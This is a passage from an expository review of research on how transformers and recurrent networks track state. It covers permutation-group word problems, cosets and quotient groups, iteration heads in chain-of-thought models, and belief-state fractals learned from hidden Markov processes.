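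Chance also affects what transformers learn when they are trained to sort. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that the random seed determines which of two solutions a small transformer learns.

### Later experiments

Other groups have since trained transformers on the same kind of task, and their results complicate the picture of a network that doubles its span at every layer. *T^2MLR* (2026) cites Li and colleagues for the view that the scan is the shallowest learnable solution known for S5. *Ceiling of a Task* reports measurements that don't quite agree, from small transformers trained on A5 with the correct product as a target at every position. Models with 2, 4 and 8 layers tracked the product over about 8, 30 and 110 positions, even in longer inputs, whereas a strict scan over pairs would reach 4, 16 and 256.

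The shallow models did better than pairwise combination allows, and the deepest did worse. A parity shortcut can't explain the shallow models' results, because every permutation in A5 is even. More likely, a layer can combine three or more neighbouring stretches at once. Attention can read several positions in the same layer, and A5 has only 216,000 possible triples, few enough for a network to learn a good part of them. The signatures are consistent with this, since a roughly exponential curve doesn't distinguish doubling from tripling. It is well supported that the models of Li and colleagues combine neighbours over a span that grows exponentially, but there is much less support for the claim that they combine them two at a time.

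Some transformers fail on shorter sequences. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), an ordinary transformer solved S5 sequences of up to 6 permutations but performed at chance on sequences of 12 or more, even with eight times the standard training budget. The standard budget was 5,000 updates, a small fraction of what Li and colleagues used, which may explain much of the difference in results.

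A more serious doubt is whether the learned procedure is general. In an ideal scan every position follows the same rule, so training on one length should help with others. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, tested for this sharing in more than 200,000 training runs on modular addition and permutations. They found that transformers shared little or nothing across lengths, and that training on several lengths sometimes hurt. They conclude that transformers learn a separate solution for each length. Recurrent networks, which apply one update rule repeatedly, did benefit from data of other lengths.

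This seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-2 models trained on 25 permutations could handle 50. The models in the two studies may have learned different algorithms, because Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't sort theirs by algorithm, and the parity-associative models of Li and colleagues failed the same test. But even the scan models failed not far beyond 100 permutations, although an ideal 12-layer scan could handle 4,096. The limit seems to come from how the network implements the scan, not from the algorithm itself. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) supports this reading by showing that a transformer with a scan built into its architecture kept its error on S5 low on sequences much longer than those in training.

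Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either algorithm to track situations described in ordinary text. They report preliminary evidence of both on a version of the task in words, with instructions such as "swap positions 2 and 3", but these are still permutations in a model trained on permutations. In the MIT article, Belinda Li makes the stronger claim that transformers "perform simulation by associative scan". The same article suggests that fine-tuning a much larger model such as GPT-4.1 would probably give similar results, since size had little effect. This extrapolates from small models and still concerns fine-tuning. The group also plans to examine models without any fine-tuning, on code and stories, which would address the question more directly.

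For models that start from random weights, even the second phase of the parity variant isn't guaranteed. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained four-layer transformers with about 3 million parameters and the same basic architecture as Pythia, again on sequences of 100 with a target at every position. After a short initial stretch that they got right, the S3 models identified the parity and then picked the correct state a third of the time. When the S5 models had the parity right, they chose the correct state 1.65 to 1.66 percent of the time, almost exactly 1 in 60. All five four-layer S5 runs in the paper's study of learning stages ended with the parity learned but not the complement.

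## Models that learn only part of the state: cosets and quotient groups

The S5 models that learned only parity are one case of a more general pattern. Zhang and Li trained the same four-layer design on more than a dozen groups. Past the first few positions, the models usually narrowed the state to a class of candidates and gave each candidate nearly the same probability. Group theory predicts both the classes and the resulting accuracy.

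### Cosets and quotients in S4

The group S4 contains the 24 permutations of four objects. Half of them are even and half are odd, so knowing only the parity leaves 12 candidate states. A finer classification sorts the 24 orders by which object shares A's half of the row and which is two places away from A. This gives six classes of four, so knowing the class leaves four candidates. For example, ABCD, BADC, CDAB and DCBA are in the same class because in each of them A shares a half with B and is two places away from C.

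Both classifications come from subgroups. A subgroup is a set of permutations that contains the identity, the inverse of each member and the product of any two members. The 12 even permutations form the subgroup A4, and the four permutations that turn ABCD into the orders above form the subgroup V4. For a subgroup H and a permutation q, the coset Hq contains every permutation we get by applying a member of H and then q. The cosets of H all have the same size and divide the group without overlap, so A4 has two cosets in S4 and V4 has six.

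A subgroup H is normal if qH and Hq are the same set for every q, as with A4 and V4 in S4. The coset of a product then depends only on the cosets of its factors, so we can multiply whole cosets. For example, the product of two odd permutations is always even. With this multiplication, the cosets form a smaller group called the quotient group. The six cosets of V4 multiply exactly as the six permutations in S3 do, so they form the S3 quotient of S4.

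The abelianization of a group is its largest commutative quotient. Its elements are the cosets of the commutator subgroup, which consists of all products of elements of the form x y x⁻¹ y⁻¹. In S4 the commutator subgroup is A4, so the abelianization keeps only a permutation's parity. The quotient S3 keeps more information but isn't commutative.

### Accuracy within a class

Zhang and Li drew each input uniformly from the whole group and measured accuracy over positions 17 to 100. If a model identifies the abelianization class but has no information about which member is correct, then

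exact accuracy ≈ class accuracy / class size

This formula has no free parameters. The table compares its prediction with how often the model got the state right when it had the class right. D4 is the group of symmetries of a square, and SL(2,3) is a group of 24 matrices.

| Group | States | Class size | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | 8 | 2 | 50% | 49.95–50.05% |
| A4 | 12 | 4 | 25% | 25.00–25.02% |
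| SL(2,3) | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.45–12.49% |
| S4 | 24 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |

The most useful comparison is between A4 and SL(2,3), which both have three classes. The classes of SL(2,3) are twice as large, and the measured exact accuracy is half as high. In one A4 model that Zhang and Li examined in detail, class accuracy was 99.96%, exact accuracy was 24.98%, and only 0.05% of the output probability fell outside the correct class. As a control, they trained the same design for equally long on C8, the eight rotations of an octagon. C8 is commutative, so each class has a single member, and the model reached 99.26% exact accuracy. All 60 members of A5 fall in one class, and accuracy on A5 stayed at about 1 in 60, which is chance.

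An accuracy of one quarter could in principle arise in other ways, so Zhang and Li also looked for the classes without specifying them in advance. For each of 41 transformers trained on nine groups, they grouped together states with similar average outputs. In 38 of the models, the resulting classes matched the abelianization exactly. The other three models separated all the states. Two of these were D4 models with very long training, and one was a 12-layer S5 model with 90% exact accuracy.

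Linear probes on the hidden vectors of A4, SL(2,3) and S4 models also identify a state's class almost perfectly, but do no better than chance at identifying its place within the class. The hidden vectors could still encode the finer information nonlinearly. In a D4 model, for example, a linear probe could not read one quantity the model had learned, because the model represented it as the product of two others.

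Training for much longer changed little. Zhang and Li trained one S4 model for five million updates, or 1.28 billion sequences. At the end, its accuracy on the exact state was at least 75% only up to position 9. Over positions 17 to 100, it identified the right class 99.67% of the time and the right member of the class 8.28% of the time. Its accuracy on the S3 quotient never exceeded 34.1%, compared with 33.3% from parity alone. A D4 model trained for just as long tracked the exact state up to position 37 after about three million updates, then fell back to position 21.

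One possible reason is that the training signals cancel. Sequences with the same class but different final states produce gradients that point in different directions, and in nine models the combined gradient at position 40 was only 0.8 to 3.3% as large as the magnitudes of the individual gradients added together. However, when Zhang and Li altered the gradients to reduce this effect, the models did not track the state exactly for any longer, so it is unclear whether cancellation is what limits them.

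### What a model can know without the order

The abelianization is also the most that a model can work out by counting inputs. An order-blind model's output depends only on how often each input occurs. Zhang and Li prove that for three or more inputs, such a model can recover a property of the product on every sequence if and only if the property is the same for all members of each abelianization class.

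One direction is easy, since order makes no difference in a commutative quotient. For the other, compare the sequences x, y, z and x, z, y. An order-blind model must give the same output for both, but their products differ by a commutator:

xyz = xzy · (y⁻¹ z⁻¹ y z)

A property that the model computes correctly on both sequences therefore can't change when we multiply by a commutator. Since x can be any element of the group, the property is constant on each coset of the commutator subgroup. The argument extends to longer sequences by adding identities at the end.

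Counts can still make some members of a class more likely than others. For example, if every input is the identity, so is the product. Zhang and Li prove that with uniformly random inputs from a finite group, this advantage disappears as sequences get longer, so the best possible exact accuracy falls to one divided by the class size. In calculations for ten groups, the advantage was at most about 0.3 percentage points by position 17. The plateaus in the table are therefore about the best that any order-blind model could achieve.

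Zhang and Li tested whether the trained models ignore order by shuffling the inputs before each position and comparing the outputs with the original ones. In 28 models across seven groups, shuffling changed the outputs a lot at positions where the model tracked the state exactly, and very little at later positions.

Later positions also don't seem to build on the class computed at an earlier one. Zhang and Li replaced the vector at position 51, just before the last layer, with one from a sequence in a different class. If the model carried the class forward, later predictions should have shifted accordingly. In the median model, 99.6% of predictions at position 56 still matched the original sequence. This fits a model that recounts the inputs at every position. The test isn't conclusive, because the replacement didn't always change the prediction at position 51, and a model could spread the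 class over several positions.

Models can learn more of the state when the inputs are less varied. One S4 model, given only odd permutations as inputs and trained with a recipe adapted from Liu and colleagues, learned the S3 quotient, which sorts the 24 permutations into six classes of four. It identified the class almost perfectly through position 20 and 72% of the time at position 100, but it picked the right permutation within the class a quarter of the time, which is chance level. Five of 21 runs across seven groups showed an intermediate quotient of this kind.

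On D4, models trained only on quarter-turns and one reflection learned the full state, with at least 99.9% accuracy. With these two inputs, the answer depends only on whether three counts are odd or even: the number of turns, the number of turns at even positions and the number of reflections. Patching experiments support the view that the models use such counts. When Zhang and Li tested these models on all eight symmetries, six of which were not in the training data, accuracy was at chance.

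### Recurrent networks and non-normal subgroups

A model can also track part of the state by following a single object. In S4, the current position of the first object, A, divides the 24 states into four classes of six. These are cosets of the subgroup that leaves A in place, and that subgroup isn't normal.

A model that reads one permutation at a time can track A's position alone, because A's next position depends only on its current position and the next permutation. A scan can't, because it combines summaries of whole stretches. Suppose the first stretch moves A from first place to third. To find A's final position, we need to know where the second stretch sends the object in third place, but the summary of that stretch records only where it sends the object in first place.

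Zhang and Li prove this in general. If we can compute the summary of a product from the summaries of its two parts, the summaries form a group, and the elements with the same summary as the identity form a normal subgroup. The classes of elements that share a summary are then the members of a quotient group. If we only need to update the summary one input at a time, the classes can be the cosets of any subgroup. Zhang and Li prove this for exact summaries and don't assume that a trained network uses them.

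The experiments fit this distinction. Zhang and Li trained five four-layer transformers on S5, checked them at 7,430 points during training, and never found classes from a non-normal subgroup. They then trained LSTMs and GRUs with about the same number of parameters. These are recurrent networks, which carry a vector of memory from one input to the next.

One LSTM learned S5 roughly one object at a time. Its accuracy plateaued at about 1 in 24, then 1 in 6, then 1 in 2, as expected if it tracked one object, then two, then three. It then learned the full state without passing through a stage where it tracked only parity. Other S5 runs took different routes, and some began with parity.

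A5 has no quotients other than the trivial one and the full group. On this group, all three LSTMs and all three GRUs went through a stage of about one-third accuracy, when they tracked the positions of only two of the five objects. Those two objects can be placed in 20 ways, and each placement leaves three possible orders for the other objects, because the permutation must be even. On average, 97% of the wrong predictions during this stage had the two tracked objects in the right places. All six networks later tracked the full permutation almost exactly, though one then lost this accuracy.

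Recurrent models don't always make this progress. At a higher learning rate, three GRUs were still below 4% accuracy on A5 after 40,000 updates. Mamba-2, a state-space model whose recurrent updates can run in parallel, behaved more like the transformers. On each of D4, A4 and S4, two of the three two-layer Mamba-2 models trained at the higher learning rate learned only the abelianization.

Zhang and Li also trained transformers that feed the final vector from the previous position back into the current one. One S4 run went through a stage with classes from a non-normal subgroup, as did a restart from the same random seed, but runs from the other two seeds with the same setup did not. The feedback also adds computation, so this is only weak evidence that sequential processing accounts for the difference.

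### The dodecahedron in the A5 networks

To see how the recurrent networks store the 20 classes on A5, Zhang and Li averaged the memory vectors for each class. In four of the six networks, the averages differed mainly along three directions, and in those three dimensions they lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron.

A dodecahedron suits A5 because its 60 rotations multiply exactly as the members of A5 do. Three of them leave any given corner in place: the identity and a third of a turn in either direction. Each of the 20 corners can therefore stand for a class of three states, and each input moves the classes as a rotation moves the corners. Three dimensions are also the fewest in which A5 can act by linear maps without every element acting as the identity. Zhang and Li fitted a rotation for each of the 60 inputs, and the rotations predicted the movement of the class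 averages with an average relative squared error of at most about 0.2%. The individual memory vectors followed the rotations less closely.

The network also uses these directions. Zhang and Li replaced only the components along them at position 50 with those from another sequence (the donor), then ran the network on the original sequence's remaining 50 inputs. Between 90.0 and 99.9% of the later predictions fell in the class the donor's state would have reached after those inputs. Replacing everything except these components left 89.1 to 99.9% of predictions in the original class. The other two networks needed seven directions, which split into a group of three and a group of four. Replacing either group alone moved at most 21% of predictions to the donor's class, but replacing both moved more than 99%.

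In the transformers, by contrast, the replacement at position 51 had almost no effect on later predictions. The recurrent networks carry the class forward as a state and update it. A replication on S5, planned in advance, was less conclusive. Only one of five LSTMs had a stage that met the selection criteria, although replacing that LSTM's memory did transfer the class.

The dodecahedron also helps make sense of an earlier disagreement about what networks learn when they multiply two group elements. Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that such networks use representations, in which matrices stand for group elements. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 for an explanation based on cosets. *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?* (Grigsby, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mentions this disagreement as a reminder that experts can differ about what a model has learned. Zhang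 and Li report that Wu and colleagues connected the two accounts in 2025 and included non-normal subgroups. Both descriptions can be true of the same network, as in the A5 networks, where the rotations are a representation of the group and the corners are cosets.

Zhang and Li also tested whether an existing theory of learning order predicts which classes a transformer learns. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti and colleagues derive that order from a score for each basic component of the group. Zhang and Li combined S3 with an independent count modulo 3 and chose an input encoding that gave equal scores to the count and to the part of S3 that parity leaves out. Three transformers learned the count and the parity with at least 98.6% accuracy, but when they had the parity right, they picked the right S3 permutation only a third of the time. So the score doesn't determine what a transformer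 learns. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers a different architecture and assumes that the scores differ.

### Four layers and exact tracking over 100 positions

Transformers can do much better than this. Li and colleagues' 12-layer models tracked the full state almost perfectly over 100 positions, and depth may explain the difference. A scan over pairs spans 2^L positions after L layers, so four layers reach only 16. Zhang and Li begin measuring accuracy at position 17, the first position that a four-layer scan can't fully cover, though they don't make this connection.

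Depth explains only part of the difference. The S4 model with five million updates tracked exactly only to position 9, short of 16, but some four-layer models got further than 16. Three D4 models trained for 600,000 updates reached positions 20, 22 and 39. *Ceiling of a Task* reports about 30 positions for a four-layer transformer on A5, while Zhang and Li's transformers stayed at chance on that group from position 17 on. D4, A4 and S4 are also solvable, so in theory they don't require a scan, although the known constant-depth solutions may need more than four layers.

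Extra layers helped, but much less than if each one had doubled the number of positions the model could track. Zhang and Li trained versions of Pythia-160M with 3, 4, 7 and 12 layers on S3. After 10,000 updates, exact accuracy fell below 98% at median positions of 6.5, 9, 15 and 39, whereas a scan over pairs could span 8, 16, 128 and 4,096 positions. On S5, they trained narrower models with 4, 8 and 12 layers, 36 at each depth. Most learned parity well ahead of the state (33, 28 and 31 models), and none showed the joint improvement in state and parity that is typical of the scan.

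Width and training may account for the rest. Li and colleagues' models were three times as wide as these S5 models and trained for about twice as many updates, on a fixed set of sequences repeated 20 times. Zhang and Li generated new sequences throughout. However, when they doubled either the width or the number of updates on D4, the models still guessed between the two members of each class beyond the first positions. Zhang and Li also tried the original S5 training procedure once, at lower numerical precision, but the model stayed at chance.

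Training was more successful with the full-size Pythia-160M on S3, where three of four runs learned something like the scan and one learned parity first. The parity-first model spread its probability evenly over the three states with the right parity, as the smaller models did. Beyond the length they tracked exactly, the scan-like models put only half of their probability on states with the right parity, and they could assign high probability to a wrong state. Identifying a quotient class and spreading probability evenly within it is therefore typical of models that learn the class first, but not of every transformer that loses track of the state.

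## Models that write out intermediate steps: one state update per token

The transformers described so far compute every state in a single pass, and Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential algorithm in them. That algorithm appears in models that write each state as a token before computing the next one. Researchers call the text a model generates before its final answer a chain of thought.

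### From depth to length

Within a single pass, the sequential algorithm needs a layer for every update, so the model's depth limits how many updates it can make. Writing the state down removes this limit. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* describes how the model turns a representation from its deep layers into an output token, which then enters the first layer as part of the input. The next update can use all the layers again, so the model can make a hundred updates in a hundred passes without needing a hundred layers.

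*Learning through Internalization* (2026) points out that each pass needs only one layer, because attention reads the current state and the matching input, and the MLP applies the rule that gives the next state. Generation takes longer because the model has to produce the states one after another. Training remains fast because the training text already contains the correct states.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, small transformers that wrote every running product solved A5 sequences of every length tested, up to 128. When filler or random tokens replaced the written products, accuracy fell to 1.5 to 1.9 percent, about the 1 in 60 expected from guessing. Models that learned to write only every k-th product also stayed at chance. Limited depth can't fully explain this, because the paper's four-layer models could track about 30 permutations without writing intermediate products. However, having a training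 target at every position probably made that task easier to learn.

### The iteration head

In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of how a trained transformer carries out such updates. In their tasks, a rule F computes each state from the previous state and one new input: s_t = F(s_{t−1}, x_t). The model receives L inputs and an end-of-input marker, then writes the L states. For parity, the inputs are bits, the starting state is 0, and F adds the new bit to the previous state modulo 2.

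To write s_t, the model needs x_t, which is L places back. L varies, so the model can't find x_t by attending a fixed distance back. A two-layer transformer with one head per layer can solve this as follows.

1. The first head attends to the end-of-input marker and copies its position, L + 1.
2. The first MLP subtracts this from the current position and adds one: (L + t) − (L + 1) + 1 = t.
3. The second head uses the result as its query, attends to position t and copies the input x_t.
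4. The second MLP combines x_t with s_{t−1}, which is the current token and so is already in the residual stream, and outputs s_t.

Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head, although it uses two heads. With the four bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the marker is at position 5 and stands for the starting state.

| Step | Current position | Current state | Position to read | Bit there | New state |
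|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 |

The last state is 1, which is correct because the input contains three ones. The iteration head attends by position, so its attention pattern doesn't depend on the bits or on the rule F. An induction head instead finds its target by matching content.

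In models trained on sequences of up to 32 inputs, the attention maps showed this pattern and hardly varied with the bits. Accuracy stayed perfect when Cabannes and colleagues restricted each head to its predicted target and dropped to near chance when they blocked either target. They also took a model trained to copy its input and retrained only the second MLP on parity. The model reached 100 percent accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs. This is good evidence that the heads fetch the input and the MLP performs the update.

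Other circuits can perform the same task. In models with small vectors, the first head sometimes copied each input's predecessor along with the input, so the second head needed to attend only to every other position. A one-layer transformer also learned to write correct parities. Parity allows such alternatives because a model could recount the bits at every step without using the states it has written. Correct written states therefore don't prove that the model computes each state from the previous one.

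### Automaton states in the neurons

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, tested transformers on three groups of 60 elements: addition modulo 60 (Z60), A5, and A4 × Z5, which pairs a permutation from A4 with a count modulo 5. A one-layer transformer that wrote out its states learned all three at every length tested, up to 100 inputs. It also succeeded when the training sequences drew their inputs from one subset of the group and the test sequences mixed inputs from the whole group. A model that had memorized input patterns would probably have failed this test.

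To find the mechanism, Zhang and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on sequences of 2 to 20 inputs and patched its components one at a time. Patching the MLPs had the largest effects. The first MLP processes the new input at the input's own position, and attention heads carry the result to the last written state, some of them through the colon token that separates the inputs from the states. The late MLPs then compute the next state, and the last one contributes 72 percent of the increase in the correct token's score.

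An automaton with 60 states and 60 inputs has 3,600 pairs of current state and input. If the automaton computes products in a group, exactly 60 pairs lead to each next state. Zhang and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the 60 pairs leading to a particular state. For each neuron, they multiplied its activation on every pair by the amount its output raises the score of that pair's correct next state. They then selected the 60 pairs with the highest values and assigned the neuron to a state if at least 12 of them (an F1 score of 0.2) lead to that state, compared with an average of one if the pairs were selected at random.

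By this criterion, they could assign 90.0 percent of the neurons in the last layer, 79.6 percent in the one before and 38.7 percent in the one before that. In the last layer, 15.5 percent of neurons matched a state's 60 pairs perfectly. The threshold is lenient, and the multiplication favours a match because a neuron's output raises a given state's score by the same factor for all 60 pairs that lead to it. A neuron that strongly promotes one state will therefore tend to select that state's pairs even if it also responds to other pairs. This makes the percentages better evidence of what the neurons write than of what activates them.

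Zhang and colleagues also compared the sets of neurons that different prompts activate. Their compression score measures how much the sets overlap when two prompts lead to the same state, and their distinction score measures how little they overlap when the states differ. Together, the two scores averaged 0.991 on A5 and about the same on the other groups. However, only one pair of prompts in 60 leads to the same state. If every pair counts equally, a model with perfect distinction and no overlap within a state would still score 0.983. The paper's plot of individual pairs shows values near 1 throughout, but a separate average for compression would be more convincing. The active neurons also seem to change from step to step. On average, 80 percent of the neurons active in the last layer were assigned to the correct state, but only a quarter of the neurons assigned to that state were active.

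Corrupting the written states gives more direct evidence of step-by-step updating. When Zhang and colleagues changed any state except the latest, the next prediction remained almost perfect, but changing the latest state reduced accuracy to 1.7 percent. We would expect this if the model applies each new input to the state it has just written, because in a group, applying the same input to two different states always gives different results. A model that recomputed the state from all the inputs would have been unaffected.

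Training on sequences with such errors raised accuracy from 1.7 to 89.6 percent. The model apparently learned to take the correct state from the previous position, where the residual stream still holds the prediction that the wrong token replaced. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to that position in the last layer, a probe's accuracy for the correct next state fell from above 90 percent to nearly zero. Blocking attention there changed little in a model trained without errors.

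In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomly left out some intermediate states from the training text. Linear probes at the current position could then read the next three states. When the researchers suppressed the first of these, the probe result for the second fell to nearly zero. The model therefore seems to compute the missing states in order, in successive layers, but only over two or three updates within a single pass. The training text for models that write only every k-th product never includes the single steps, which may explain why the models in *Ceiling of a Task* failed where these succeeded.

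The learned automaton doesn't work at every length. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 20 inputs was 98 percent accurate at length 21, 53 percent at 23 and 0 percent at 30, whereas an LSTM remained perfect. The update rule is the same at every step, so it shouldn't depend on length. The transformer might be failing to find the right input, which does depend on length, but Zhang and colleagues don't establish the cause.

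### How fetching and updating develop during training

Forner, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model*, simplified the network until they could describe its training with three equations. Their model tracks one object among 32 positions through ten permutations, drawn from a set of 32, and writes down the object's position after each one. All sequences have the same length, so the right permutation is always ten places back and the attention head doesn't need to learn subtraction. The model replaces the usual MLP with one learnable matrix for each permutation. It averages these matrices, weighted by attention, and applies the result to the current position.

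Three quantities summarize the model's progress. A is the attention on the correct permutation, R measures how well each matrix matches its own permutation, and S measures how much it resembles the others. Leaving out constants and a shared factor that shrinks as predictions become confident, they change at these rates, where d is the number of permutations:

- A: A(1 − A)(R − S)
- R: A + (1 − A)/d
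- S: (1 − A)/d

At the start, attention is uniform, so A is 1/10, and R and S are both about zero. A then barely changes, because attending to the right permutation doesn't help while all the matrices are equally uninformative. The matrices learn first, and since the model still averages over all ten permutations in the sequence, R and S both rise, which Forner and colleagues describe as a mixed heuristic. R rises faster, and the gap between them gradually makes correct attention useful. As attention improves, the matrices receive a cleaner signal, which improves attention further. S stops growing once attention is almost perfect.

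These equations imply that R would initially grow about eight times as fast if attention were correct from the start. This fits an experiment in which Cabannes and colleagues first trained a model for 200 epochs on a different iterative task, where it formed an iteration head. The model then learned parity in fewer than 300 epochs in total, compared with about 1,000 from scratch.

Forner and colleagues also explain why the accuracy of the last written state rises so suddenly. If each step is right with probability ρ, all ten are right with probability ρ¹⁰. With a small correction for errors that happen to cancel, their formula gives a final accuracy of about 3 percent (chance level) when ρ is 50 percent, 36 percent when ρ is 90 percent, and 90 percent when ρ is 99 percent. Steady improvement in single steps therefore looks like a jump in final accuracy.

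The three equations closely match the average of 100 simulated training runs, though the predicted jump comes slightly too early. Forner and colleagues consider similar phases plausible in less specialized networks but haven't tested this. Their model also has fixed embeddings and values, and its use of a separate matrix for every permutation builds in the division between fetching and updating.

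### Pretrained language models

The evidence from larger pretrained models is less complete. *Ceiling of a Task* gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters a verbal version of the A5 problem, in which an object with 60 named orientations goes through a series of rotations. The prompt listed the result of every rotation from every orientation. With its full chain of thought, the largest model got 62 percent right after four rotations and 29 percent after eight. With filler in place of the chain, no model exceeded 3 percent at any length. The models clearly depend on what they write, but these results don't show how they compute it. A lack of depth probably doesn't explain failure at only four rotations, especially since the models did equally badly on Z60, where adding up the inputs is enough.

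Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, studied the internals of two pretrained models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The models had to count records such as "Seoul received a score of 86" scattered through passages of about 10,000 tokens. When the models answer directly, some attention heads spread their attention over many records at once. When the models reason first, they list the records one by one, and certain heads attend mainly to the next record to be listed. Switching off these heads increased failures to list the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 7 for random heads in the same layers.

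Shan and colleagues then tested whether the models keep track of their place in the list. They used unnumbered lists and copied the activations at one item onto the item before it. If those activations encode the model's place, the model should skip a record. Qwen did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when the item's own activations were copied in. After nearly all of these skips, the models continued correctly from the new place without further copying.

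Shan and colleagues tested where the final count comes from by deleting the representations of either the original records or the written list. Accuracy stayed at 97 percent for Qwen and 70 percent for Gemma without the records, but fell to 1 percent for Qwen and 15 percent for Gemma without the list.

This is causal evidence that pretrained models fetch one item at a time and carry their progress forward through the text they write. It is weaker evidence that they use a counter, because the copied activations also contain the name of the last city listed, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge. The models could instead be retrieving whichever record follows that city. The researchers haven't identified the circuit that performs the update. Counting is a much easier test than A5, since every update adds one and the order of the records doesn't affect the total.

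## Models trained on hidden Markov data: belief states in the activations

In the word problem, the inputs determine the state exactly, so a model that computes correctly doesn't need to represent uncertainty. Many other sequences give only partial evidence about the process that generated them, so the best possible forecast depends on a belief state. Shai and colleagues looked for belief states in the activations of trained transformers.

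### Hidden Markov models and the exact update

A hidden Markov model has a set of hidden states, a vocabulary of tokens and one matrix T(k) for each token k. The entry in row i and column j of T(k) is the probability that a process in state i emits k and moves to state j. The sum of these matrices gives the transition probabilities between states.

Suppose an observer knows these matrices and holds the belief state η, written as a row of probabilities. When token k arrives, Bayes' rule gives

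new belief state = η T(k) / (sum of the entries of η T(k))

The product adds up the probabilities of all transitions that could have emitted k, each weighted by the probability of its starting state. The sum in the denominator is the probability of k given the preceding tokens, so the same calculation also gives the next-token prediction.

Mess3 is a process with three hidden states and three tokens, both numbered 0 to 2. At each step it moves to either of the other states with probability x each, and otherwise stays where it is. The state it is now in emits its own token with probability α and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two. With α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the process stays put 70 percent of the time, and each state emits its own token 60 percent of the time. The chance of staying in state 0 and emitting a 0 is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The full matrix for token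 0 is:

| From | To state 0 | To state 1 | To state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| State 1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| State 2 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The observer starts by assigning probability 1/3 to each of the three states. The columns of T(0) add up to 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, so after one 0 the belief state is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). If another 0 follows, the first entry of η T(0) is 0.60 × 0.42 + 0.20 × 0.09 + 0.20 × 0.09 = 0.288, and the other two entries are 0.052 each. Dividing by their sum, 0.392, gives about (0.735, 0.133, 0.133).

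| Tokens so far | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.392 |
| 0, 0 | 0.735 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.422 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.788 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.433 |
| 0, 1 | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 | 0.329 |
| 1, 0 | 0.513 | 0.316 | 0.171 | 0.373 |

Each additional 0 raises the probability of state 0 by less. That probability approaches but never reaches 9/11, or about 0.82. The limit is below 1 because the process may have just changed state. The last two rows show that order matters, because the more recent token is stronger evidence of the current state.

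### A fractal in a triangle

The three probabilities add up to one, so we can plot a belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about each state. Each token corresponds to a fixed map from the triangle into itself. With the values above, the map for token 0 shrinks the whole triangle to a smaller one towards the corner for state 0. Every belief state that follows a 0 is in this smaller triangle, and the maps for tokens 1 and 2 produce two more like it.

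The token before the last one matters in the same way. Each of the smaller triangles contains three even smaller ones, one for each possible earlier token, and so on without end. The full set of belief states is made up of three shrunken and distorted copies of itself, which makes it a fractal. The maps that produce these copies form an iterated function system. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, plot the belief states of several three-state hidden Markov models and find a wide variety of shapes, many of them fractal.

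The Mess3 process has three hidden states, but predicting it perfectly requires an unlimited number of belief states. This makes it a demanding test of whether a network represents belief states, since its activations are unlikely to match the intricate pattern these states form by accident.

### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences of ten tokens. The model had one attention head per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. They set α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, so the states lasted longer and the tokens were more informative than in the example above. They gave the model only the tokens and trained it only to predict the next one.

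They then calculated the exact belief state for every possible input and used linear regression to predict it from the final residual stream. The predictions had a mean squared error of about 0.0004 and formed the fractal when plotted in the triangle.

A regression on 64 dimensions has many free parameters, so Shai and colleagues checked whether it could have produced the fractal by itself. In one control, they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, which keeps the fractal as a target but breaks its link to the tokens. The regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle. In another, they fitted the regression on 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the other 80 percent, and the error stayed about the same. When they repeated the analysis at several checkpoints during training, the fractal emerged gradually, and the error fell along with the network's prediction loss.

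In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 networks on the same data for ten million steps, ten times as many as in the original experiment. The readout error and the excess prediction loss both kept falling, roughly as power laws. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the readout error eventually rose and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network settles on a close approximation of the belief states because a finite transformer can't compute them exactly.

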